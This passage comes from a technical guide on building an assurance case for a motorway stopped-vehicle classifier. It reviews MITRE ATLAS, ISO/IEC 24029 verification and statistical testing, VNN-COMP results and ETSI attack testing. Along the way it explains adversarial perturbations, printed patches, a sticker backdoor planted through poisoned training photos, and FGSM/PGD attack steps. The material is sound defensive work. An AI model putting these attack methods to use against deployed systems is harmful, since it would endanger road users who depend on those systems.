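MITRE links a mitigation to a technique to assert that the mitigation is relevant to it. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), which turns ATLAS into executable rules for rating risk, treats these links as a relation between a set of techniques T and a set of mitigations M. A pair (t, m) either belongs to the relation or does not, without a number for how much m reduces the success of t. The framework describes the mitigations as "technology agnostic abstractions" and needs a separate specification to connect them to inspectable evidence.

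The framework also divides the mitigations for each technique into core and optional ones. It gives an attack the lowest feasibility rating only if the core mitigations are uniformly strong and the optional ones are adequate. An operator could use these rules to rate attacks consistently, but the ratings would still rest on the assumption that the core mitigations work.

The mitigation entries provide little support for that assumption. Each lists a description, the relevant stages of the life cycle and a category, but has no field for effectiveness. Of the 16 highest-numbered mitigations, all of which MITRE has added since March 2025, 12 cite no references. The other four mostly cite tools, guides and papers on training methods.

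The entry on deepfake detection, for instance, seems relevant to the tax fraud and suggests what a detector might look for, such as unnatural facial movements, but it gives no detection rates. Against poisoning, MITRE recommends recording each dataset's source and every change to the dataset. The motorway supplier could use such records to support A3 by showing which pictures came from the operator's own cameras, but the records would not reveal a yellow sticker in a stranger's photograph. For the printed sheet, the operator might turn to D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, but MITRE has not yet defined the digital artifacts that would link physical countermeasures to a defence in D3FEND.

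"AI Red Team", which MITRE added in July 2026, could contribute more to G5. Under it, an organisation should define the attacker's objectives, access, knowledge and capabilities, and consider physical as well as digital attacks. The testers should record both successful and unsuccessful attacks and retest the system after any correction. This would produce evidence about the operator's own classifier, and the testers could draw on the ATLAS techniques for attacks to try. However, the organisation sets the criteria for success, as with NIST's quality metrics.

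The operator can also use mappings from ATLAS to other documents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* refers to a companion report, SAFE-AI, that maps ATLAS threats to controls in NIST's SP 800-53. This mapping may help the operator find a suitable control, but it does not measure whether the control stops the attack.

### Studies of coverage

Assessments of ATLAS disagree about its coverage. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds gaps in its coverage of content safety, attacks that combine several types of input, and coordination between agents. It also criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, by contrast, counts exploitation of trust between agents among the best-covered areas, along with prompt injection and the integrity of training and supply chains.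 Cisco was presenting its own framework, which gave it a reason to look for gaps. For an assurance case, though, relying on documented attacks is also a strength, because a reviewer can often trace an entry to a published account.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) takes a more empirical approach, searching the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports of harm involving AI), the research literature and machine-learning software repositories for threats missing from ATLAS. It then maps these threats onto ATLAS tactics stage by stage. Several of the database incidents it lists are conventional attacks that did not use adversarial inputs, and one of them put human life at risk. This comparison can show that ATLAS is incomplete but cannot measure the extent of the gap.

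Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between surveys. If two independent surveys find a and b animals, with m in both, the population is roughly ab/m. The same method applied to two incident collections with 20 and 30 attacks, 6 of them in both, would give an estimate of about 100 attacks in total. But ATLAS and the AI Incident Database are not independent, because some ATLAS entries, including those on Tay and the deepfake tool, cite the database. This inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Even with independent collections, the method would leave out attacks that nobody had noticed.

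## Mathematical proof: ISO/IEC 24029-2

A mathematical proof can cover every change within a perturbation budget, so it can show that none of them makes the motorway classifier miss a stopped vehicle. A list of attacks or a case report cannot show this. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is a standard on using such proofs for neural networks.

The first part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is an overview published as technical report TR 24029-1. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) is an identical European edition. The report defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances" and groups assessment methods into three families. Statistical methods measure performance on a dataset and compare it with a target. Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in a set. Empirical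 methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. The operator might measure how far the recognition rate falls when the lens is dirty, prove that the label survives every small change to a picture, or park a van in a closed lane and observe the result. The report treats each family as a partial indicator, to be combined with the others. A draft third part of the series covers sampling, which belongs to the statistical family.

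The report also sets out a workflow in which the team states the robustness goals, plans the tests, runs them, analyses and interprets the results, then decides whether the system met the goals. If it did not, the team returns to an earlier step and may add goals or change the metrics. A reviewer should ask for the goals as they stood before the first test, since a team could otherwise keep changing the metric until the system passes.

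The second part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is an international standard on formal methods. It is still in its first edition, according to ISO/IEC's catalogue. ISO/IEC has also drafted 42119-3, a specification on verifying and validating AI systems that includes formal methods, but the draft went back to the committee in October 2025.

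In the standard's three-step method, the user describes the system in a mathematical model, states the requirement mathematically, and applies a formal method, which yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Modelling a neural network is easy because it is already a mathematical function, and most of the judgement goes into stating the requirement.

### Four robustness properties

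A requirement applies over a domain, meaning a set of possible inputs that the user describes by attributes such as the size of a face in a picture. ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires these attributes to be clearly defined and describes four properties that a user can check over a domain.

| Property | What it concerns | Possible motorway question | What the criterion states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether the output stays the same | Do all slightly altered versions of a picture keep the label "stopped vehicle"? | Domain, output values and expected property ("shall") |
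| Sensitivity | How much the output varies | If a network estimated the distance to a vehicle, how far could dirt on the lens shift the estimate? | Domain and thresholds ("shall") |
| Relevance | Which inputs affect the output most | Does the label depend mainly on the pixels showing the vehicle? | Domain and expected results, or a way to judge them ("should") |
| Reachability | Which states the system can get into over several steps | Can the lane stay open for a minute with a vehicle stopped in it? | States to reach or avoid, from given initial states |

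Sensitivity suits networks that estimate a number. Relevance looks promising against backdoors, because a check might reveal that the classifier gives great weight to a yellow sticker, but only if somebody runs the check on a picture with a sticker. ISO/IEC accepts that experts may disagree about whether a relevance result is acceptable, and suggests a vote as one way to settle it. Relevance evidence is therefore closer to expert judgement than to proof. Reachability requires a model of the environment, so for the motorway the result would be only as good as the model of the traffic.

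Stability is closest to the operator's claim about evasion, and ISO/IEC recommends it for classification. A classifier f is locally stable around a picture x, with budget ε, if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one pixel value. The formula does not require f(x) to be correct. A classifier that labelled every picture "clear" would be perfectly stable, so the operator has to know the right label y from another source and prove that f(x + δ) = y.

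A local property such as this one covers only inputs close to one sample, whereas a global property covers all possible inputs. ISO/IEC notes that global properties are easier to define when each input variable has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, where an engineer can state the valid range of each variable. Engineers can't define pictures of a motorway this way, because no set of pixel ranges separates them from meaningless images.

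### A proof by hand

A network with two inputs is small enough to check on paper. Let x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and let

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), score = h₂ − 2·h₁.

A positive score means "vehicle". The unaltered input gives h₁ = 0.1, h₂ = 0.9 and a score of 0.7.

If each input can change by up to ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic uses these ranges to bound the network's output. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.3, so h₁ is at most 0.3. The sum x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.7, so h₂ is at least 0.7. The score is therefore at least 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1. Since this is positive, every input in the region gets the label "vehicle". The proof does not require testing individual inputs.

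| ε | Lower bound from intervals | True minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Proof |
| 0.15 | −0.2 | 0.1 | Inconclusive |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Counterexample at (0.7, 0.2) |

At ε = 0.15 the property is true, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it, because the bound for h₁ uses the highest value of x₁ while the bound for h₂ uses the lowest, and x₁ cannot take both values at once. At ε = 0.2 the property is false. Running the network on the input (0.7, 0.2) confirms this, giving h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0.9 and a score of −0.1. The negative interval bound was not enough to show that the property is false, since the bound was also negative at 0.15. Showing this took a specific input, which is why many verifiers begin by searching for one with an ordinary attack such as Projected Gradient Descent.

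For this network, the interval bound is 0.7 − 6ε and the true minimum is 0.7 − 4ε. Intervals can therefore prove stability up to about ε = 0.117, although the network is stable for every ε below 0.175. ISO/IEC 24029-2 allows the user to ask either whether the label holds at a given budget or how large the stable region is.

### Abstract interpretation and solvers

Interval arithmetic is the simplest form of abstract interpretation, which replaces a single input with a description of a whole set and carries the description through each layer. The resulting set contains every output the network could produce and usually some that it could not. Descriptions that record how quantities depend on each other give tighter results. At ε = 0.15, for example, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.4, and over that range h₁ never rises above the straight line ⅔(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2). Substituting the line for h₁ gives

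score ≥ (7x₂ − x₁ − 0.8)/3.

This has a minimum of 0.1, at x₁ = 0.65 and x₂ = 0.25, which proves the property that could not be proved with intervals. The bound happens to be exact here. Linear bounds rarely are, but the most successful current verifiers are based on them. Other tools use zonotopes, shapes that also represent dependence on shared inputs.

A solver instead searches the region for an input with a score of zero or less. If it shows that none exists, the property holds. In the example, it could split h₁ into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the score is 3x₂ − x₁, which is at least 0.1 when ε = 0.15. Otherwise, h₁ is zero and the score is at least 0.6. The score is positive in both cases, so the property holds.

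Given enough time, this method always settles the question for networks built from such pieces. But each unit that could be zero or positive doubles the number of cases, so 300 such units would give about 10⁹⁰ cases. Practical tools therefore use branch and bound. They calculate bounds first, split the problem where the bounds are inconclusive, and discard each part once they have proved it.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how these methods apply to several kinds of network. Most current networks are piecewise linear, like the one in the example. Transformers are harder to analyse because their self-attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input.

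### The claim that a proof supports

The proof at ε = 0.15 supports the claim that this network gives a positive score to every input with x₁ between 0.35 and 0.65 and x₂ between 0.25 and 0.55. The claim names a network, an input region and a property, and it does not extend beyond them. With invented details, the motorway version might look like this:

| Label | Element | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G6 | Goal | Version 3.1 of the classifier labels every picture within ε = 2/255 of test picture 17 "stopped vehicle" |
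| Sn3 | Solution | The verifier's result for version 3.1, picture 17 and ε = 2/255 |

The proof stops applying if the supplier retrains the classifier, or even rounds its weights to run it on cheaper hardware. The region also has to describe what enters the network. If the roadside equipment compresses and shrinks each picture first, a proof about the processed picture gives little assurance about changes to the original.

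Within those limits, the evidence is unusually strong. If the verifier is correct, the step from Sn3 to G6 is deductive, as *Assurance 2.0* calls for. G6 doesn't depend on assumption A3 about the training data, because the verifier checks the finished weights, however the supplier obtained them.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Developers of verification tools compare them each year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams entered that year, one of which withdrew, and that the problems came from 25 benchmarks. By the following year there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The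 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The tool α,β-CROWN won both times. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, although nearly a third of those problems concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Its results on individual benchmarks varied much more:

| Benchmark (2026) | Parameters per network | Input values | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
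|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16, an image classifier also in the 2025 competition, is roughly 1,800 times the size of the larger transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Some of those properties allow changes to only a few pixels, whereas the transformer benchmark allows a change of 1/255 to every pixel value. The designers of the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks also removed pictures that a simple method could verify, so the results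 understate how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary pictures. But the transformers had only two or three layers. If the motorway supplier switched to a large model that accepts both images and instructions, that model would be far outside the range of the competition.

The traffic-sign results are closest to the operator's problem. No tool proved any of the properties, mostly because the properties were false. Verification cannot make a fragile network robust, so the supplier would first have to train a robust one.

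Training a network for verifiability can reduce its ordinary accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks that one of the organisers trained so that verifiers could prove as many properties as possible. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the standard network for ε = 2/255 classified 83.5% of unaltered pictures correctly. For 66.0% of pictures, the classification was correct and α,β-CROWN could also prove that it was stable. At ε = 8/255 these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. On one network, 14% of verification attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds. A motorway classifier with two classes might do much better, but goal G3 allows it to lose only half a percentage point of ordinary accuracy.

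### Errors in verifiers

A verifier is a program and can contain bugs. In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN received one penalty for an incorrect result, while two other established tools, nnenum and NeuralSAT, received 58 and 94. Penalties also cover missing or invalid counterexamples, so not all were for false proofs. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with no penalties.

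A tool can avoid penalties even if some of its proofs are wrong, because the rules accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. But the benchmark's designers had already removed most of the images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers. Two other benchmarks contain problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples, and an operator choosing a verifier should give more weight to those results.

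Some tools also report a property as verified without having proved it. SobolBox searches for the output's extremes by sampling, and its developer describes its positive results as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV has a mode for larger networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Sn3 should therefore record the tool's mode as well as its name.

A further gap comes from rounding. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds at every step, and two computers may round differently. This matters only when a score is extremely close to the boundary, so the operator can deal with it by requiring a small margin above zero. For stronger evidence, a second program could check a written proof from the verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, the operator can run two verifiers that do not share code.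 SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, for instance, would not qualify because they use the same library to calculate bounds.

### What the operator still has to supply

The standard does not set a value for ε, so an operator could satisfy the requirement to define a domain by choosing a value so small that almost any network would pass. A proof cannot establish whether an ε of 2/255 is enough, because that depends on the acceptance threshold.

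The printed sheet on the lorry fits no simple region. It changes only a small part of the picture, but it can turn a dark pixel almost white, a change of nearly 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. No useful classifier is stable for ε anywhere near that size. A uniformly grey picture, with every value at 0.5, is within 0.5 of every possible picture, so a classifier stable at ε = 0.5 would have to give it the same label as both the stopped vehicles and the empty roads, which need different labels.

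The operator could try a different region, in which the pixels in a 40-by-40-pixel square may take any value and all others stay fixed. Verifiers accept regions of this shape, but the square has 923,521 possible positions in a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel picture, and the square's size would change with the lorry's distance. The region would also include patterns that no printer could reproduce, so a counterexample might not be a feasible attack.

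Researchers have begun to verify networks against physical changes, but on a small scale. One benchmark in Ladner and colleagues covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of 0.00025 degrees, which is less than wind would move a roadside camera. Another puts a network that generates distorted handwritten digits in front of the classifier and verifies the two together. The same approach might work for printed sheets, but the proof would cover only the sheets that the generator could produce.

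G6 also fits poorly with the operator's own attacker model. An attacker who makes tiny changes to every pixel would normally need access to the picture after it leaves the camera, which A2 rules out. G6 would become useful if A2 failed, but an intruder with access to the feed could replace the whole picture. They would have a reason to stay within 2/255 only if they had to avoid alerting staff watching the same feed.

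Local proofs also leave out almost every picture the cameras will record. Even if the operator verified all 10,000 test pictures, a new picture would fall outside every verified region if it differed from each test picture by more than the budget in just one pixel. A passing cloud is enough to cause such a difference. Extending the results to new pictures again depends on A1, the assumption that the test pictures resemble those in service.

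The operator could instead run the verifier on each picture as it arrives. If the label is stable within ε of the received picture, and the attacker changed the original by no more than ε, then the original has the same label. The reasoning is valid, but verification may take too long. In several image benchmarks, verifiers could not solve some pictures within the limit of 100 seconds each, and the lane has to close within seconds.

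The standard offers little protection against poisoned training data. ISO/IEC recommends that training data be representative of the data expected in service, which would not exclude an attacker's photographs. A proof rules out any backdoor whose trigger fits inside the region, but the yellow sticker changes a few pixels by much more than 2/255. The classifier could therefore pass the check around every clean test picture and still classify the car bearing the sticker as "clear".

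## Statistical measurement: draft ISO/IEC 24029-3

Proofs about individual pictures do not show how the motorway classifier behaves on everything else the cameras record. The usual way to find out is to test it on a sample. ISO/IEC (2025) describes how to do this for neural networks in the draft third part of the 24029 series, *Methodology for the use of statistical methods*, dated 8 December 2025. The operator could use it to support claims about rain, dirt and faulty sensors, but it is much less useful for claims about attackers.

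The draft is not yet a standard. National standards bodies finished voting on it on 28 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and approval requires support from at least 75% of the members who vote. ISO/IEC's catalogue does not give the result and still lists the document as under development. The document was also not among the final drafts that ISO (2026) circulated in July. According to its cover, the text may change without notice, so an assurance case that relies on it should give the date of the draft.

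### Conditions inside and outside the domain

Before testing, an organisation has to define the domain in which it intends to use the system and decide which kind of robustness to assess. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within that domain, such as a noisy microphone for a speech recogniser. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness concerns inputs from outside the domain, or familiar inputs in different proportions. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech recogniser that is intended for equal numbers of men and women but ends up with 80% male speakers.

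The same thing could happen on the motorway. Suppose the classifier recognises 99.8% of stopped cars but only 95% of stopped motorcycles. If 2% of stopped vehicles are motorcycles, the overall rate is 99.7%. During a motorcycle rally, that share might reach 40%, and the overall rate would fall to 97.9%. This is below the 99% in goal G3, although the classifier is no worse at recognising either kind of vehicle. An attacker can choose to arrive on a motorcycle, which makes the share 100% and the rate 95% for that attack.

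Several of the draft's requirements would improve the operator's ordinary safety argument. The team has to test meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as rain at dusk, as well as each one separately. Once the system is in service, the team has to collect representative data regularly and repeat the assessment. The draft also recommends a statistical check when a hardware change alters the network's arithmetic. This check would help the motorway supplier if it rounded the network's weights.

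### Performance drop and targeted tests

The simplest of the draft's five methods subtracts performance under unexpected conditions from performance under expected ones. If the classifier recognises 99.5% of stopped vehicles in clear weather and 97% in fog, the drop is 2.5 percentage points. As with stability, a small drop does not show that the classifier's answers are correct.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier benchmark for image classifiers, uses a more elaborate version. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, and adds up the increases in error over clean pictures. It then divides this total by the same total for AlexNet, an older network, so a network whose error rises half as much as AlexNet's scores 0.5.

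Testing at fixed severity levels can miss weaknesses between and beyond those levels. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested 14 corruptions over a continuous range, from the original image to one with no visible information left. They found weaknesses that existing benchmarks had not detected, and a larger robustness gap between networks and people than previously measured.

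A targeted test suits a disturbance that engineers understand well enough to model. They apply the disturbance to many inputs and count how often the system responds wrongly. One example in the ISO/IEC draft swaps neighbouring characters in a sentence to imitate typing errors and checks whether the output changes. This test does not need correct labels because it only compares two outputs.

The two methods can give different answers on the same data. Suppose the operator adds artificial rain to 1,000 pictures. The classifier gets 30 pictures right only when they are dry, and another 30 right only when they are wet. The performance drop is zero, but 60 labels have changed, so the targeted test has a failure rate of 6%. The failure rate is the relevant figure for an argument about stability.

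The operator could also photograph the same lorry with and without a printed sheet. ISO/IEC calls such a pair minimal if the two pictures differ only in the condition under test. The resulting failure rate would be good evidence about that sheet, but an attacker could print a different one.

### Estimated failure probability

When failures are rare, ordinary sampling requires many trials. If one random disturbance in a million changes the label, the operator would need about a million trials to see one failure. The draft therefore uses methods from reliability engineering, where analysts estimate the probability of rare failures by simulation.

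One technique, multi-level splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The analyst draws random disturbances, keeps the tenth that bring the classifier closest to an error, generates new disturbances from those, and repeats. If it takes six rounds to reach an error, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Each round may need only thousands of trials. ISO/IEC acknowledges that these methods, unlike a sound proof, give no guarantee. They can produce counterexamples, since each round moves closer to failure, but they estimate only a probability under an assumed distribution of disturbances.

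The draft describes two ways to measure a model's uncertainty. Shannon entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its confidence in one answer. With two classes, a 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit and a 99/1 split about 0.08 bits. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input several times with different parts of the network switched off and measures how much the output varies. The draft treats low values of both as signs of robustness. This is risky when there may be an attacker, because a classifier that is 99% confident the road is clear has low entropy even if a backdoor caused that answer.

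### Methods for comparing models only

ISO/IEC says that two of the five methods should be used to compare models, and not in isolation as an absolute assessment.

The first uses separability metrics to estimate a lower bound on the smallest input change that would alter the network's decision. The draft cites a method that does this by estimating a local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the score can change near a given input. If the score is m above the decision boundary and cannot fall by more than K per unit of input change, no change smaller than m/K can alter the label.

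The two-input network from the proof by hand shows how the estimate can go wrong. Its score is 0.7 at the input (0.5, 0.4). Where x₁ is larger than x₂, the score is 3x₂ − x₁, so changing both inputs by the same amount in the worst direction lowers the score by four times that amount. The true limit is therefore 0.7/4 = 0.175. Where x₂ is larger, the score is x₁ + x₂ and falls by at most twice the change. An analyst whose samples all fell in that region would calculate 0.7/2 = 0.35, twice the true limit. This is unlikely in a network this small, but a large network has vast numbers of such regions, and the steepest could be very rare. The cited method uses extreme value theory to estimate the maximum from the samples, which improves the estimate but does not make it a proof.

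The second comparative method measures curvature. It assumes that real data lie on a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible inputs, much as photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. The network maps this surface to a surface of outputs. The argument is that a less curved output surface means a more robust network. A supplier could use curvature to choose between two candidate classifiers, but the operator could not use it to determine how large an input change either one can withstand.

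### The clause on adversarial robustness

ISO/IEC classes adversarial robustness as part of in-domain robustness, with good reason. A picture of a stopped lorry with a few faintly altered pixels still shows a stopped lorry, so the supplier should not be able to dismiss such an attack as outside the intended use.

However, the rest of the in-domain method is not well suited to assessing attacks. The assessment starts from disturbances the system is "likely to encounter", whereas attackers look for inputs that are unlikely to occur by chance. A team can work down from the intended domain or up from problems observed in real data, but the draft has no procedure that starts from an attacker's goals and capabilities.

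The draft's clause on measuring adversarial robustness is two sentences long and contains no requirements. Under it, a team can calculate the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation, using methods such as the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD). The clause also lists mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, without explaining how that would produce an altered input. It doesn't specify how large the perturbation should be, how long the attack should run or what the attacker knows. The draft doesn't mention poisoning. A separate specification on red teaming, 42119-7, which ISO's catalogue lists at an early stage, may eventually cover some of this.

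FGSM calculates the gradient ∇L of the error for the correct label, then moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

FGSM sets any pixel value outside the valid range to the nearest valid value. If the gradient stayed the same throughout the step, no other change within the budget would raise the error more. At the input (0.5, 0.4), a single step with ε = 0.2 raises x₁ and lowers x₂, giving (0.7, 0.2) and a score of −0.1. This is the same counterexample as in the proof by hand.

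The gradient usually changes along the way, so PGD recalculates it after each of its smaller steps. Testers often start PGD from several random points within the budget, and the same small network shows why.

The input (0.4, 0.45) scores 0.85, and each value may change by up to 0.25. Both gradients are positive, so FGSM lowers both values and stops at (0.15, 0.2) with a score of 0.35. PGD from the original input ends at the same point, because x₁ stays below x₂ and the direction never changes. The input (0.65, 0.2) is also within the allowed change, and it scores −0.05. PGD finds it only from starts where x₁ is larger than x₂, which is true of about 40% of random starts. A tester who tried one random start would miss the failure about 60% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a tester who tried ten. Both could truthfully report that they had used PGD at a fixed maximum perturbation,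 as the draft suggests.

The measured misclassification rate is therefore a lower limit on the classifier's real weakness. Every failure the tester finds is genuine, but a stronger attack may find more.

### Random and chosen changes

Deliberately chosen changes shift the score of a linear classifier with n inputs √n times further than random ones. For example, suppose a classifier has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and labels every test picture correctly with a margin of 200, meaning that the score is 200 above the decision boundary.

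If each input moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the standard deviation of the total shift is 0.05 × √10,000 = 5. Changing the label takes a shift of more than 200, or 40 standard deviations. More than 7,000 of the 10,000 inputs would have to move in the harmful direction by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, puts the probability below e⁻⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁴⁷.

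An attacker who knows the weights can move all 10,000 inputs by 0.05 in the harmful direction. This lowers the score by 0.05 × 10,000 = 500, from 200 above the boundary to 300 below it. Changes of just over 0.02 per input would be enough to cross the boundary. More than 10²⁶⁵⁰ patterns of ±0.05 change the label, but they are a tiny fraction of the roughly 10³⁰¹⁰ possible patterns.

The draft's measurements give very different impressions of this classifier:

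| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Performance drop under random changes of ±0.05 | None |
| Labels changed in a targeted test with the same noise | 0% |
| Estimated probability of failure | Below 10⁻³⁴⁷ |
| Curvature added by the classifier | None, because its score is linear |
| Smallest change that alters the label (separability) | About 0.02 per input |
| Misclassification rate under FGSM at ε = 0.05 | 100% |

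Apart from the attack, only the separability figure shows the weakness, and ISO/IEC advises against using that figure alone. A team that chose its method from the first four rows could follow the draft and conclude that the classifier was extremely robust.

Real networks are not linear and the gap will vary, but a failed random test still refutes a claim of robustness to attacks of the same size. If random noise changes the label, an attacker limited to perturbations of that size can change it too. Passing the test does little to support the claim.

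### The rule of three

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a random test produces no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the rate were higher, a test of this size would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

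The trials have to be independent draws from the distribution the claim is about. Three thousand frames from 30 video clips may be little more informative than 30 independent trials, which would only bound the rate below about 10%. An operator who wants to make a claim about pictures in general can add noise once to each of 3,000 pictures, because adding it 3,000 times to one picture would only support a claim about that picture.

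With invented details, the second version would look like this in the operator's argument:

| Label | Element | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | Goal | Random noise changes the label that version 3.1 gives to fewer than 0.1% of pictures |
| C5 | Context | The noise moves each pixel value up or down by 0.05, independently and with equal probability |
| A5 | Assumption | The 3,000 pictures are an independent random sample of what the cameras record |
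| Sn4 | Solution | Test report: one trial on each of 3,000 pictures, with no changed labels |
| G8 | Undeveloped goal | For at least 99.9% of pictures, no change of up to 0.05 per pixel value alters the label |

Sn4 supports G7 with 95% confidence if A5 is true. It does not support G8, because G7 covers only one random change to each picture, while G8 covers every possible change. The two goals otherwise have the same pictures, the same size of change and almost the same percentage. The linear classifier would easily satisfy G7 but fail G8 on every picture.

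Even G7 assumes that an attacker gets only one attempt. If the failure rate for random noise were exactly 0.1%, an attacker guessing at random would succeed after about 1,000 attempts on average.

Sampling can contribute to G8 if the operator uses it to choose the pictures and uses a stronger method to examine the changes to them. ISO/IEC presents statistical methods as complementary to formal ones, and combining them lets local proofs support a claim about pictures that nobody has verified. If a verifier proved that all 3,000 randomly chosen pictures were stable at ε = 0.05, the rule of three would support G8 as written. A more realistic result might be proofs for 2,400 of them (80%), in which case the operator could claim with 95% confidence that at least 78% of pictures are provably stable. Replacing the verifier with PGD would take less computation, but the claim would then cover only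 that attack with those settings.

The percentage still describes pictures that occur by chance. G8 would allow one picture in a thousand to be unstable, and an attacker needs to arrange only one of those. An attacker who knows the classifier can look for the scenes where it is weakest, perhaps a dark motorcycle at dusk, and wait for the right evening to stop in the lane.

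## Attack testing and attack-potential ratings

A random sample of traffic rarely includes the scene an attacker would choose, so the operator also needs testers who deliberately search for such scenes. ETSI's technical report *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) describes ways to generate test inputs, decide when to stop testing and judge the results. Evaluators of ordinary IT products rate the effort a successful attack takes on a points scale from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security evaluation.

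### Techniques and the knowledge they need

ETSI took some of its techniques from conventional software testing and others from research on adversarial examples.

| Family | What the tester looks for | Knowledge needed | Motorway example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Errors on altered inputs that put the network into unfamiliar states | The network's internal activity | Add noise to pictures and keep those that produce new activity |
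| Metamorphic testing | A broken relation between two outputs | A relation that ought to hold | A mirror image of a stopped lorry should keep its label |
| Differential testing | Disagreement between two systems | Outputs; a version for neural networks also uses gradients | Compare two suppliers' classifiers |
| Full-knowledge attacks (12 techniques) | A small change that causes an error | The model's internals | Follow the gradient |
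| Zero-knowledge attacks (8 techniques) | The same | Queries, or a substitute model | Adjust the picture and watch the output |

ETSI also grades each attack technique on the computation it needs, the number of queries it makes and the quality of its examples, meaning how close they stay to the original input. The Fast Gradient Sign Method needs little computation but produces low-quality examples, while the slower Carlini/Wagner attack produces very good ones. A test report that lists only fast, low-quality attacks is weak evidence. Closeness matters less for the printed sheet, which can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes.

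ETSI says security testing should extend to the training data, but the techniques it describes all generate inputs for a trained model. Differential testing might still help against poisoning. The supplier could train a second classifier on the operator's footage alone and run both classifiers on the downloaded public images, which include the attacker's photographs. The classifiers should disagree about many of the attacker's photographs, but they would also disagree about many harmless images, so someone would have to review the results.

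### What a failed attack shows

In ETSI's terms, a test case passes when it detects no vulnerability, so a failed attack counts as a passed test. The result shows only that this attack, with these settings, did not succeed on these pictures. The classifier may have withstood the attack, but the tester may also have stopped too early, made a programming error or chosen an attack that the defence happens to disrupt. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, is a checklist of the most common mistakes they had seen in evaluations of defences. A reviewer can use it to question a good result.

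Two simple checks can expose a faulty test. With an unlimited perturbation budget, an attacker could replace the whole picture with an empty road, so an attack that still fails is not working properly. A full-knowledge attack should also do at least as well as a zero-knowledge one, because an attacker with full knowledge can still use any zero-knowledge attack. If the full-knowledge attack does worse, the operator's testers need to fix it before counting its failures as evidence.

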